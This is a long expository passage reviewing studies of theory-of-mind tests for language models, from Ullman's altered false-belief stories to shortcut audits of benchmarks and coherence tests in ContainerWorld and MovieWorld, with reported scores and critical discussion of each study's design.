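A model that ignores what Sally can see from the window makes the kind of mistake that Ullman collected in early 2023. He changed a few details in two stories from Kosinski's study and recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 (which the study calls GPT-3-davinci-003) gave to each ending. In one story, Sam's popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and in the other, Mark moves John's cat from the basket to the box. GPT-3.5 had answered the original versions correctly, giving probabilities of 98–99% to the endings in which Sam believes the popcorn is chocolate and John believes the cat is in the basket.

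| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | No way to tell | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| A glass chest and a clear plastic box replace the basket and the box | In the box | In the chest (94%) |
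| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | On the box | On the basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | In the box | In the basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | In the basket (99%) |

Every wrong answer here would be correct for the original story, as the pattern-completion view predicts. The error about Mark is the most obvious, because he moved the cat himself. Hints did not help much. With the transparent containers, GPT-3.5 still chose the chest when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

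Some answers were unstable. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 wrote that Sam believed it was full of chocolate, but it favoured "popcorn" (58%) when completing a sentence about what she loves eating. An accidental extra space in the prompt changed that to "chocolate" (53%). Ullman first reported the "chocolate" answer as another failure and later corrected the report.

Some of the intended answers are less secure than others. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds popcorn either, so the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" has no correct ending. In the phone-call story, John believes that Mark will move the cat, but the story still ends with the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Ullman also accepted that some errors might come from poor understanding of the scene, or of words such as "in" and "on",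 and not only from a lack of theory of mind.

These figures are out of date, but models after GPT-3.5 still made some of the same errors. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, found that GPT-4 got 97% of the original object-moving stories right but failed when the containers were transparent or the object was on them rather than in them. Newer models had improved on the stories in which someone tells the character about the move.

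### The step from seeing to knowing

To find out where the reasoning fails, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, edited the transparent-container story one step at a time. Each edit states an inference that readers normally make themselves. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They used 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times on the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

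| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

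The last two versions are controls. They show that an extra sentence, a mention of Anna's mind or the word "recognises" was not enough to produce GPT-4's gain. The gain also appeared in nearly all the stories, so it was probably not a random effect of new wording.

Answering correctly takes several inferences. The container is transparent, so Anna sees the ice cream when she looks at it and knows what it is. Since this delights her, she must love ice cream. When Pi and colleagues supplied the inference that Anna recognises the contents, GPT-4 usually made the rest. It could use Anna's belief to explain her delight, the part that looks most like reasoning about minds. Its errors came from the earlier step of inferring what a person in front of a transparent container will notice.

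Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, therefore attribute many of these errors to gaps in the model's knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. They suggest that the inference is harder for a model trained only on language because it has never seen a transparent bag. On this reading, the altered story mainly tests physical common sense, and a low score is weak evidence about whether the model can reason about beliefs.

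This seems only partly right. The physical fact that anyone can see inside the container made no difference to GPT-4's score, but GPT-4 did better when the story stated what Anna herself looked at and recognised. Working out what someone knows from what is in front of her is as much a part of theory of mind as working out what she will do. In Baker and colleagues' causal model, the first inference covers the links from the situation to perception and from perception to belief. Pi and colleagues also call such inferences "arguably crucial parts of a Theory of Mind". They conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns, but that its theory of mind was less robust than people's.

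One possible objection is that the successful edit almost states the answer. A model could also pass by giving the real contents whenever a character "recognises what is inside". The controls rule out reliance on the verb alone, but not on this slightly longer phrase. The missed inference also explains GPT-4's errors much better than GPT-3.5's, since GPT-3.5 did little better than chance with the same edit.

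### New stories for reasoning models

Models could have trained on Ullman's stories by 2026, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026). In one, a transparent shoe box holds toys but has a Nike label. In another, a driver who can't read comes to a road sign. The researchers tested four reasoning models (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini), as well as Claude with its reasoning switched off.

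A response earned two points if the answer and the reasoning were both correct, one if the reasoning came close or the model changed its answer when asked to explain it, and none if the reasoning was wrong. The researchers then halved the scores, so the maximum for each question was 1.

The models solved most of the stories. On the ten questions covering five of the seven kinds of alteration, Claude scored 10, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5. Claude scored 7 without reasoning. In the other two kinds, the containers were transparent or the object was placed on things instead of in them. Every model scored zero on both, except that GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers.

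Claude scored lower without reasoning partly because it gave wrong answers that it could correct. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label on it and then reads "nike shoes". Claude first answered that he believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys and pointed out that Jake had just put them there. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that reasoning helps a model use an existing ability more reliably, rather than giving it a new one.

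The sample is very small, with one story for each kind of alteration and two questions about each story. The scores are all 0, 0.5 or 1, which is consistent with one graded answer per question. Five models failing the same story is much weaker evidence than five models failing fifty different ones, because a flaw in the story would affect all five models. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a story about the person who moved the object, the cleanest of Ullman's alterations, but their results don't include scores for it.

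### Are the expected answers right?

In the story with "on", Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. The models had to say where he will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The expected answer was the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view.

That answer is doubtful because this version leaves out Ullman's statement that John looks around the room. As Adu walks through the door, he may well still think the flower is on the chest, but a moment later he will see that it isn't. "The chest" is a reasonable answer for what he believes as he arrives, and "the suitcase" for what he believes after looking. The transparent-container story has the same problem, because Adu's flower goes from a clear plastic bag of water to an aquarium and the story doesn't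 state when, or whether, he notices it.

The wording of some other stories is also confusing. In one, a friend tells Jake to ignore the Nike label on a box of toys. The model must then judge whether the statement "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it" is true or false. DeepSeek R1 correctly worked out that Jake knew about the toys, and reasoned that he should not be delighted. But it then mistook the statement for part of the story and answered "true".

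### People make some of the same errors

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on 757 people. It used three stories, each in its standard form and four altered forms: transparent containers, "on" instead of "in", a message about the move, and a question about the mover. Each person read only one version of one story, so about 50 people answered each version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B answered each version 15 times in separate chats.

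People also tended to fail the versions with transparent containers and with "on". They often answered that the character would look in the object's original place, even though the "on" stories stated that the character looks around the room. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed both of these versions and the one with the message, which people handled much better.

Strachan and colleagues point out that in the two versions people found hard, the character can learn about the move only after coming back. The message, by contrast, changes his belief before he returns. People may therefore have understood "When John comes back home, where will he look for the cat?" as a question about the belief he arrives with. The question is also odd when the cat is in plain view, since he won't have to look for it. Children's errors on true-belief stories may have a similar cause.

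In de Haan and colleagues' 2026 results, the models failed the same two kinds of story that people had failed. All four reasoning models solved the phone-call story, which people had solved but GPT-4 had not. On these few stories, the clearest difference between people and models in 2023 had disappeared by January 2026.

Models and people may still make these errors for different reasons. A person might answer "the chest" because of how they understand the question, while a model might do so because most similar stories end that way. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether the errors, in either people or models, came from following a familiar script or from overlooking the physical details.

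### Picturing the scene or following a template

De Haan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the need to picture the scene. People who imagine Adu walking into the room see the flower at once, and they may forget how much this helps. A model has to work it out from the words, reasoning in several steps about where he is facing and what could block his view. They also cite a story in which a boy spills flour all over a kitchen and his father remarks how clean it is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father had not noticed the mess, which is hard to believe if you picture the room.

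Two results count against this explanation. People can picture the scene, yet many gave the same answer as the models. The models also did well with the transparent shoe box, which is just as visual. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 got full marks on it, and Grok-3-mini lost only half a point. The shoe box was probably easier because the story states that "you can see what is inside", and because Jake has never seen the box before and so, unlike Adu, has no earlier belief to give up.

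The rival explanation is that models follow a familiar template instead of the story's details. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the flower fits this well. It lists each event in order, including Adu's return, and then concludes, "This is a classic false belief task". It never mentions what Adu would see on entering the room. De Haan and colleagues discuss the template explanation but prefer their own, partly because recognising a famous test couldn't account for the models' progress on other kinds of social story. That is a good argument against the idea that models only match templates, but a template could still mislead them in the stories that resemble it most. Claude's summary is only suggestive, though, because a written summary may leave out what determined the answer.

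Riddles provide stronger evidence that templates can have this effect. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and no trick is needed. With extended reasoning off, nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 85% of the original riddles correctly but only 51% of the altered ones. In a group of 100 people, 51% of answers to the original riddles and 81% of answers to the altered ones were correct. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

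The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and checked how closely it could reproduce the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. A lack of mental pictures does not easily explain this pattern. The effect varied widely, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detected that the trick had been removed. The experiment also does not show how these models would perform with extended reasoning on.

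Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the problem, according to results from 2025 that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The test used reworded Sally-Anne-type stories in which the character's belief was sometimes false and sometimes true. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. The extra reasoning made the model answer "false belief" more often without making it better at telling the two kinds of story apart. Pang and colleagues expected this error from models trained on theory-of-mind tasks. It is not a general effect of reasoning, however, because OpenAI's o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%.

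The template and the missed inference may together cause these errors. In Pi and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy from 20% to 90% even though the story kept its familiar form, so the template can't have been overriding everything in the text. Consistent with the mixed account, the template may have supplied the answer when the model did not work out for itself what Anna knew.

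Researchers could separate the two influences by telling Adu's story in a form unlike the Sally-Anne test, such as a police report or a complaint to a landlord, without stating what he sees. The errors should become much rarer if the template causes them, but remain if the models can't infer what is visible. The story would also have to specify which moment the question is about, and people should answer it first.

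### Models from late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of models from the second half of 2026 on Ullman's altered stories. The closest evidence is *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which tested models in September on 1,800 questions about nested beliefs. When prompted to write out their reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both answered about 59% correctly. The main tests did not request extended thinking, so they probably understate what these models can do.

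When the researchers asked for the answers with another method, called HOPTRACE, both models reached about 70%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 46% to 72%. This suggests that some of the original errors came from how the models approached the questions, not from a missing ability. But the questions are about nested beliefs, so the scores don't show whether the newest models would still say that Adu will go to the chest.

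## Whether high scores on social tests come from shortcuts

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to small movements that his questioners made without noticing. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the term "Clever Hans" effect for models that pass social tests through memorisation or crude rules. Such rules rely on shortcuts, which are surface cues that let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. If a model's high score comes from shortcuts, we can't infer much from it about how the model would handle a new situation.

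### Averages that hide failures

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, the 2023 study by Shapira and colleagues that measured the effect of Ullman's alterations, also tested 15 models on six sets of social questions. It compared their scores with those of a program that always gives the most common answer. On stories about faux pas, in which someone says something tactless without realising it, GPT-4 scored 27%, lower than this program.

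Average scores also hid large differences between types of question. ToMi is a set of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories with questions about facts and beliefs. GPT-3.5 answered 70% of all ToMi questions correctly, but only 46% of those about false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest judging a test's difficulty by the lowest score on any part of it.

Models that improved on one kind of story sometimes got worse on another. An older GPT-3 model, davinci-002, got 67% of the stories with transparent containers right and 71% of those in which the object was on things instead of in them, while GPT-4 got 0% on both. The older model probably wasn't better at tracking beliefs, because a model could get these altered stories right by always naming the object's actual location. That shortcut would get every ordinary false-belief story wrong, and davinci-002 did do worse than GPT-4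 on those. GPT-4 may partly have switched to a different shortcut.

### Stories chosen because models fail them

A fixed set of stories can miss a model's weak points, so *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a particular model gets wrong.

Each story is a sequence of actions in which characters enter or leave a room, move or change an object, or tell each other things. Some characters watch in secret, and others miss an event because they are looking at their phones. The correct answers come directly from the records of the program's belief tracker. In a human check, 99% of the answers were judged correct.

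The search then works as follows:

1. The program extends a partial story by three actions in several different ways.
2. The model under test answers questions about each version.
3. The program gives each version $s$ a score $f(s)=g(s)+h(s)$. Here $g$ is the model's accuracy, and $h$ is a small penalty if random continuations rarely meet the researchers' requirements, such as a set number of characters.
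4. It continues from the versions with the lowest scores, and stops after testing 50.

In December 2024, GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on one group of stories in which characters moved objects between containers and rooms. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on a group in which some characters watched secretly and others were distracted. These questions asked only what one character believed, not what that character thought someone else believed.

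Such figures describe the worst cases and would be low even for a fairly good model. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and each story has five independent questions, there is a 79% chance that it gets at most one answer right on at least one of 50 stories. GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample of questions from all the stories chosen to be hard for it and 68% on stories chosen to be hard for Llama, so some of the difficulty was specific to the model for which the stories were chosen.

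Many of the failures came on questions that didn't involve differing beliefs. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time when the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% of the time when every character would have given the same answer and it only had to keep track of the facts. Sclar and colleagues conclude that poor tracking of the world is one cause of poor theory of mind.

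### Simple rules that pass the tests

The opposite problem is a test that a solver can pass without tracking beliefs. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight theory-of-mind tests for this. They showed a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to suggest rules that might work without reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same test. A rule $r$ counted as a shortcut if

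$$A(r)-A_0\ge 0.2,$$

where $A(r)$ is its accuracy and $A_0$ is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The difference also had to be statistically significant. In a separate check, they measured how well surface features, such as an option's length or its overlap with the story's wording, predicted whether the option was correct.

Four of the eight tests had shortcuts.

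| Test | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's place when the outermost character in the question left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | Name the only or most prominent room, or the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Answer "yes" if the text names the person, and reject any option saying that the text "does not provide" something | 86% where the rules apply |
| ToMi | Give the last container for "really" or "now", and the first for "beginning" | 75% |

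The ToMi rules are hardly shortcuts, because an object is in the last place where someone put it. They show that ToMi's average score reveals little about belief tracking, but they don't show that its belief questions are easy to answer without tracking beliefs. The Hi-ToM result is more surprising because the test was designed to be hard. For *HI-TOM*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that generates stories about five characters, with questions about up to four nested beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) points out that guessing would be right only about 6.7% of the time, since each question has 15 options.

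In one of the stories, all five characters start in a workshop with a pear in a red chest. Without the distracting details and the misleading claims at the end, it goes like this:

| Event | Where the pear is |
|---|---|
| Emma moves the pear and leaves | Blue suitcase |
| Charlotte leaves | Blue suitcase |
| Benjamin leaves | Blue suitcase |
| Aiden moves the pear and leaves | Blue crate |
| Isabella moves the pear and leaves | Red chest |

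A question in Hi-ToM's format would be, "Where does Charlotte think Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is?" Charlotte is the outermost character, and the pear was in the suitcase when she left, so the rule gives "blue suitcase". Tracking beliefs gives the same answer in more steps. When Charlotte last saw the pear, it was in the suitcase, and Aiden and Isabella were in the room with her. She doesn't know they moved it later, so she expects each of them to think it is still there and to assume the other does too.

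If the question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is, the rule gives "red chest", because the pear was there when Isabella left. But Isabella and Aiden both saw Charlotte leave while the pear was in the suitcase, so the right answer is again "blue suitcase". Such cases should be common, because He and colleagues chose the characters for their questions at random. With four named characters, the outermost one is the first to leave only a quarter of the time. The rule therefore seems unlikely to reach 95% overall, or the 99% that Zhong and colleagues report for three and four nested beliefs, unless their program used a condition that the published wording leaves out.

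A slightly different rule answers both questions correctly by giving the pear's location when the first of the named characters left. It works because all of them have seen the same things up to that moment. The rule correctly summarizes belief tracking in stories where people only move things and leave, but it would fail if Charlotte looked back through a window.

A model may not use a shortcut even when a test allows one. On the four flagged tests, the rules scored more than ten points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been applying them consistently. We have stronger evidence that GPT-4 used a cruder shortcut in June 2023. On questions about two nested beliefs, it repeated its answer to the simple belief question 72% of the time, although the correct answers to the two questions matched only 31% of the time.

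### What models learn from flawed tests

Shortcuts matter more in training, because the model sees thousands of correct answers and can learn the rule behind them. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer ExploreToM questions correctly. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 95.8%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 34.2%. A 3-billion-parameter version reached 96.4% on ExploreToM and also got worse on Hi-ToM. The larger model did clearly better on cleaner data but had no such advantage on ExploreToM. This fits a simple rule that even a small model can learn.

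A rule of naming the last container would also explain the drop in scores on Hi-ToM. In the story about the pear, that rule gives the answer "red chest" for everyone, including the four people who left before Isabella put the pear there.

ExploreToM can be a hard test in one study and a source of shortcuts in another because its difficulty depends on what a model has already learned. The search keeps stories that an existing model gets wrong, but doesn't check whether a simple rule would get them right. In December 2024, GPT-4o could not have learned which kinds of answers were most common in ExploreToM, but a model trained on the data can. The search may even strengthen such patterns. For example, if a model names an earlier container too often, the search will tend to keep stories in which the last container is correct.

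Training on ExploreToM can also raise scores. When Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 80,000 examples, its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 30% to 59%. Their training data balanced the types of question and included versions of the stories rewritten as natural prose. In a separate experiment, they found that a high proportion of stories in which characters' beliefs differ was crucial for improving on ToMi. The choice of examples may therefore explain why the two teams got opposite results, but they also started from different models. Hi-ToM is one of the flagged tests, so neither the rise nor the fall cleanly measures theory of mind.

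### Reinforcement learning on cleaner data

Zhong and colleagues then compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on tests in which their audit had found no shortcuts. These tests included OpenToM, which has questions about locations and attitudes in stories about people who move objects, and ToMATO, which uses conversations. In supervised training, the model learned to give the correct answer directly. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning in several attempts at each question, and training made the more successful attempts more likely.

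| What the researchers tested | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM questions of the kinds used in training | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM stories moved to hospitals, museums and airports | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Beliefs about beliefs, after training only on simple beliefs | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| OpenToM stories edited to reverse the answer | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
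| ToMATO conversations edited to reverse the answer | 68.0% | 73.8% | 85.3% |
| ExploreToM, after training only on OpenToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Moving the stories to hospitals and airports is the easiest change, because it keeps their structure. The edited stories are a better test. GPT-5 identified the words that determined the answer and changed them, for example from "like" to "dislike", so a model that relied on the rest of the story would be wrong.

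These scores also tell us how often a model must have followed the change. If $a$ is its accuracy on the original stories and $b$ its accuracy on the edited ones, the share of originally correct answers that were also correct after the edit is at least

$$\frac{a+b-1}{a}.$$

On OpenToM, the result is 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised training. The model trained by reinforcement learning usually responded to the detail that mattered, even though that detail had never been identified for it.

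These results are good evidence that training can teach more than shortcuts, but they don't show that the cleaner tests are free of shortcuts. The audit could find only rules that a language model generated or features that the researchers measured. Scores after supervised training dropped 17 points on the edited OpenToM stories, which suggests that some misleading cues remained. The experiments also didn't go beyond two levels of belief, because Zhong and colleagues knew of no clean data with more.

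### Whether the written reasoning does the work

The method that used reinforcement learning also let the model write out its reasoning, while the other method did not. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning but made the model answer immediately, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, below both other methods. The advantage therefore seems to come from combining reinforcement learning with written reasoning. But they did not test supervised training on examples of good reasoning, which might have worked as well.

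They also took the trained model's reasoning, removed the final answers and gave the rest to the original model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The text clearly contained useful information, but this could simply have been the answer in other words. For example, "Sally last saw the marble in the basket" nearly states where she will look for it.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had found much less need for written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on questions from ExploreToM and in the style of Hi-ToM. Reinforcement learning made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses 88% shorter and raised its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 41% to 79%. The smallest models often repeated the final answer in place of reasoning. Supervised training without any reasoning worked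 at least as well, bringing the 7-billion-parameter model to 87%, compared with 83% for reinforcement learning.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to shortcuts in the tests Lu and colleagues used. This is plausible because a model that has learned a simple rule doesn't need to work through the story. But written reasoning added only about 3 points on ToMATO, which also passed the audit, so its benefit varies even among the cleaner tests.

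Correct answers can also come with poor reasoning. After reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, the 7-billion-parameter model got 94.3% of that test right, but a language model rated its written reasoning 1.0 out of 10 for logical consistency, down from 4.5 before training. In Zhao and colleagues' "mirage" study, networks also reached correct answers after writing incorrect steps.

Flawed reasoning from one model can help another. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini reasoning written by a 3-billion-parameter model. They describe this reasoning as shallow and imprecise about beliefs, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions with four nested beliefs from 30.5% to 76.2%, or to 55.8% when they removed the concluding sentence. Better reasoning from a larger model raised accuracy to 91.8%, or to 77.3% without the concluding sentence. Such gains don't show that every step in the reasoning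 is valid or that the model that wrote it tracked the characters' beliefs.

A more direct test would change one step in the model's reasoning and leave the rest alone. If the reasoning includes the sentence "Charlotte last saw the pear in the suitcase," researchers could replace "suitcase" with "crate" and let the model continue. If the model's answer stayed the same, that sentence probably did not determine it.

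### How much language statistics explain

None of these tests shows how much a model can learn about false beliefs just by predicting text. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied 41 openly available models from five families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is there. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the".

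The design rules out several shortcuts. Each story mentions both places twice, and the researchers varied which place came first and which came last. A model that always named the first place, the last place or the wine's actual location would be right only half the time. To do better, a model has to use information about whether David was there.

Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to this information. That count may be too low, because the stories used only 12 basic scenarios and the researchers applied a strict correction for testing so many models. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, got 74.5% right, and the average was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in model size. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, 613 people were right 82.7% of the time.

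Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities could explain people's answers. For every model, knowing whether David was present improved predictions of people's answers even after accounting for the model's probabilities. Text prediction, at least as these models learned it, therefore produces some sensitivity to beliefs, but less than people have. The researchers suggest that people may also rely on something other than language, such as social interaction. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because a larger or better-trained model might close the gap.

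People and models were both more likely to choose the original place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", whether or not he had seen the move. This may be because writers often use "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or false, which a model can learn from word patterns alone. The effect in people was close to the middle of the models' range, so language statistics could fully account for this bias in people, though not for their ability to take into account what David saw.

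Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because companies don't disclose enough about how they train them. They also measured only next-word predictions, without letting the models reason in writing first. Their results therefore show what a range of mostly small and medium-sized models had learned from text by about 2024. The leading models of late 2026 might do considerably better on the same stories.

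## Whether one model of a mind serves prediction, explanation and action

Someone who understands David should be able to predict that he will look for the wine in the garage, infer from seeing him walk there that he doesn't know the wine has been moved, and, if they want to help, tell him that it is in the fridge. If a language model represents David's mind in the way structured simulation requires, the same representation should serve all three purposes. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, and for much of that test they don't need to decide which answers are right.

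### What makes a theory of mind a theory

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as a set of principles about how mental states cause behaviour, and argue that it should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines a person's beliefs, desires and costs in the same systematic way each time. An abstract theory applies the same principles whether people are choosing between fruits, films or anything else. A consistent theory uses the same principles for prediction and explanation, so the beliefs and desires inferred from an action would also predict that action.

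A model can pass the tests of abstractness and consistency with a poor theory of people, because the tests don't penalise it for reasoning differently from people. Suppose a model expects people to seek out food they dislike. It would be wrong, but it would still be consistent if it inferred from someone's choice of an orange that he dislikes oranges.

### Predicting and explaining in ContainerWorld

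The main test is set in a small invented world called ContainerWorld. John stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, and a covered basket sits about fifty steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. John can't see inside, so he has to act on what he believes. He likes apples, oranges or both, and wants one piece of fruit.

John can have one of three beliefs about each container, which makes nine pairs of beliefs, and one of three sets of desires. That gives 27 combinations. A sensible John uses the near box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes. If he likes only apples, he crosses the room when he thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples or both. That is two combinations, and liking only oranges adds two more, so he crosses in 4 of the 27, or about 15%.

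An observer who doesn't know John's beliefs or desires can work backwards from what he does. If all 27 combinations are equally likely at the start, the chances change like this:

| What the observer has seen | John likes both fruits | Only apples | Only oranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| John opens the near box | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| John crosses to the basket | 0% | 50% | 50% |

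If John crosses the room, he doesn't like both fruits, because if he did, he would have been happy with anything in the box. This assumes that John never makes a mistake. If he went to the wrong container 5% of the time, seeing him cross would leave a 9% chance that he likes both. Opening the box tells the observer little, since John does that in most combinations.

### What GPT-4o did

In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict John's choice for every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, 243 questions in all. They compared its answers with those of a program that reasons like the sensible John. In the conference version of the paper, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) report that the two agreed 87% of the time.

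That figure is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "box" would give 85% agreement. But the published percentages imply that GPT-4o predicted 34 of the 36 crossings, and always answering "box" would miss all 36. In most of its errors, GPT-4o predicted a crossing that the sensible John wouldn't make. It was therefore using John's beliefs and desires, and Muchovej and colleagues accept that it may have a coherent theory of mind.

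MovieWorld, a second scenario meant to have the same logic as the one with the boxes, tests whether GPT-4o's model of a mind is abstract. Alex is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and Alex has beliefs about the genres but doesn't speak the language well enough to check. The earlier film corresponds to the near box, and waiting for the later one corresponds to walking across the room. GPT-4o's agreement with the sensible program fell to 60% in MovieWorld. Its action predictions in the two worlds correlated at only .48, although a single abstract theory should produce a correlation close to 1.

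The researchers then reversed the questions, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking for his beliefs, his desires or both. They tested these inferences for consistency with GPT-4o's predictions in two ways. The strict test uses Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of Sally walking to the box, to calculate from those predictions which beliefs and desires GPT-4o should infer if it uses one theory for both tasks. The lenient test checks only whether GPT-4o would predict the character's action from the beliefs and desires it inferred.

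| What GPT-4o inferred | Correlation between the two worlds | Passed the lenient test in ContainerWorld | Passed the lenient test in MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | .78 | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | .18 | 58% | 83% |
| Both together | .39 | 56% | 89% |

On the strict test, GPT-4o's inferences in ContainerWorld did not correlate positively with the inferences its predictions implied. In MovieWorld, the correlations were .57 for desires, .03 for beliefs and .13 for both together, according to an earlier, shorter report, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

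The lenient test is harder to interpret. The earlier report calls the MovieWorld figures "striking agreement", while the later paper treats the same figures as a failure because they fall short of 100%. A program that ignored the action and always inferred the same beliefs and desires would score 50% on the last row, because in any given situation those beliefs and desires lead to only one of the two actions. GPT-4o's 56% in ContainerWorld is barely better than that, but its 89% in MovieWorld is much better. The paper's conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated" therefore fits ContainerWorld better than MovieWorld.

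The .78 for beliefs, which looks like the best evidence of an abstract theory, may have a simpler explanation. The questions stated what the containers or films really were, so a model that assumed the character's beliefs were true would give matching answers in both worlds without inferring anything from his actions.

### How well the result stands up

The two worlds are not quite equivalent, because crossing a room takes effort, whereas someone at a film festival may not mind waiting 85 minutes. GPT-4o's errors fit this explanation. In MovieWorld it chose the later film in all 36 cases where the sensible program did, and in 97 others. In 171 of the 243 cases, the two films suit Alex equally well and only the wait separates them. Judging by the agreement figures, GPT-4o chose the later film in about half of these, as if the wait didn't matter. This assumes that the researchers counted a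 tie as a disagreement when they compared GPT-4o with a program that ignores costs. A different view of waiting can't explain all the errors, though. On the same assumption, GPT-4o also chose the later film in 11 of the 36 cases where only the earlier one suited Alex. It made the corresponding mistake in ContainerWorld only twice.

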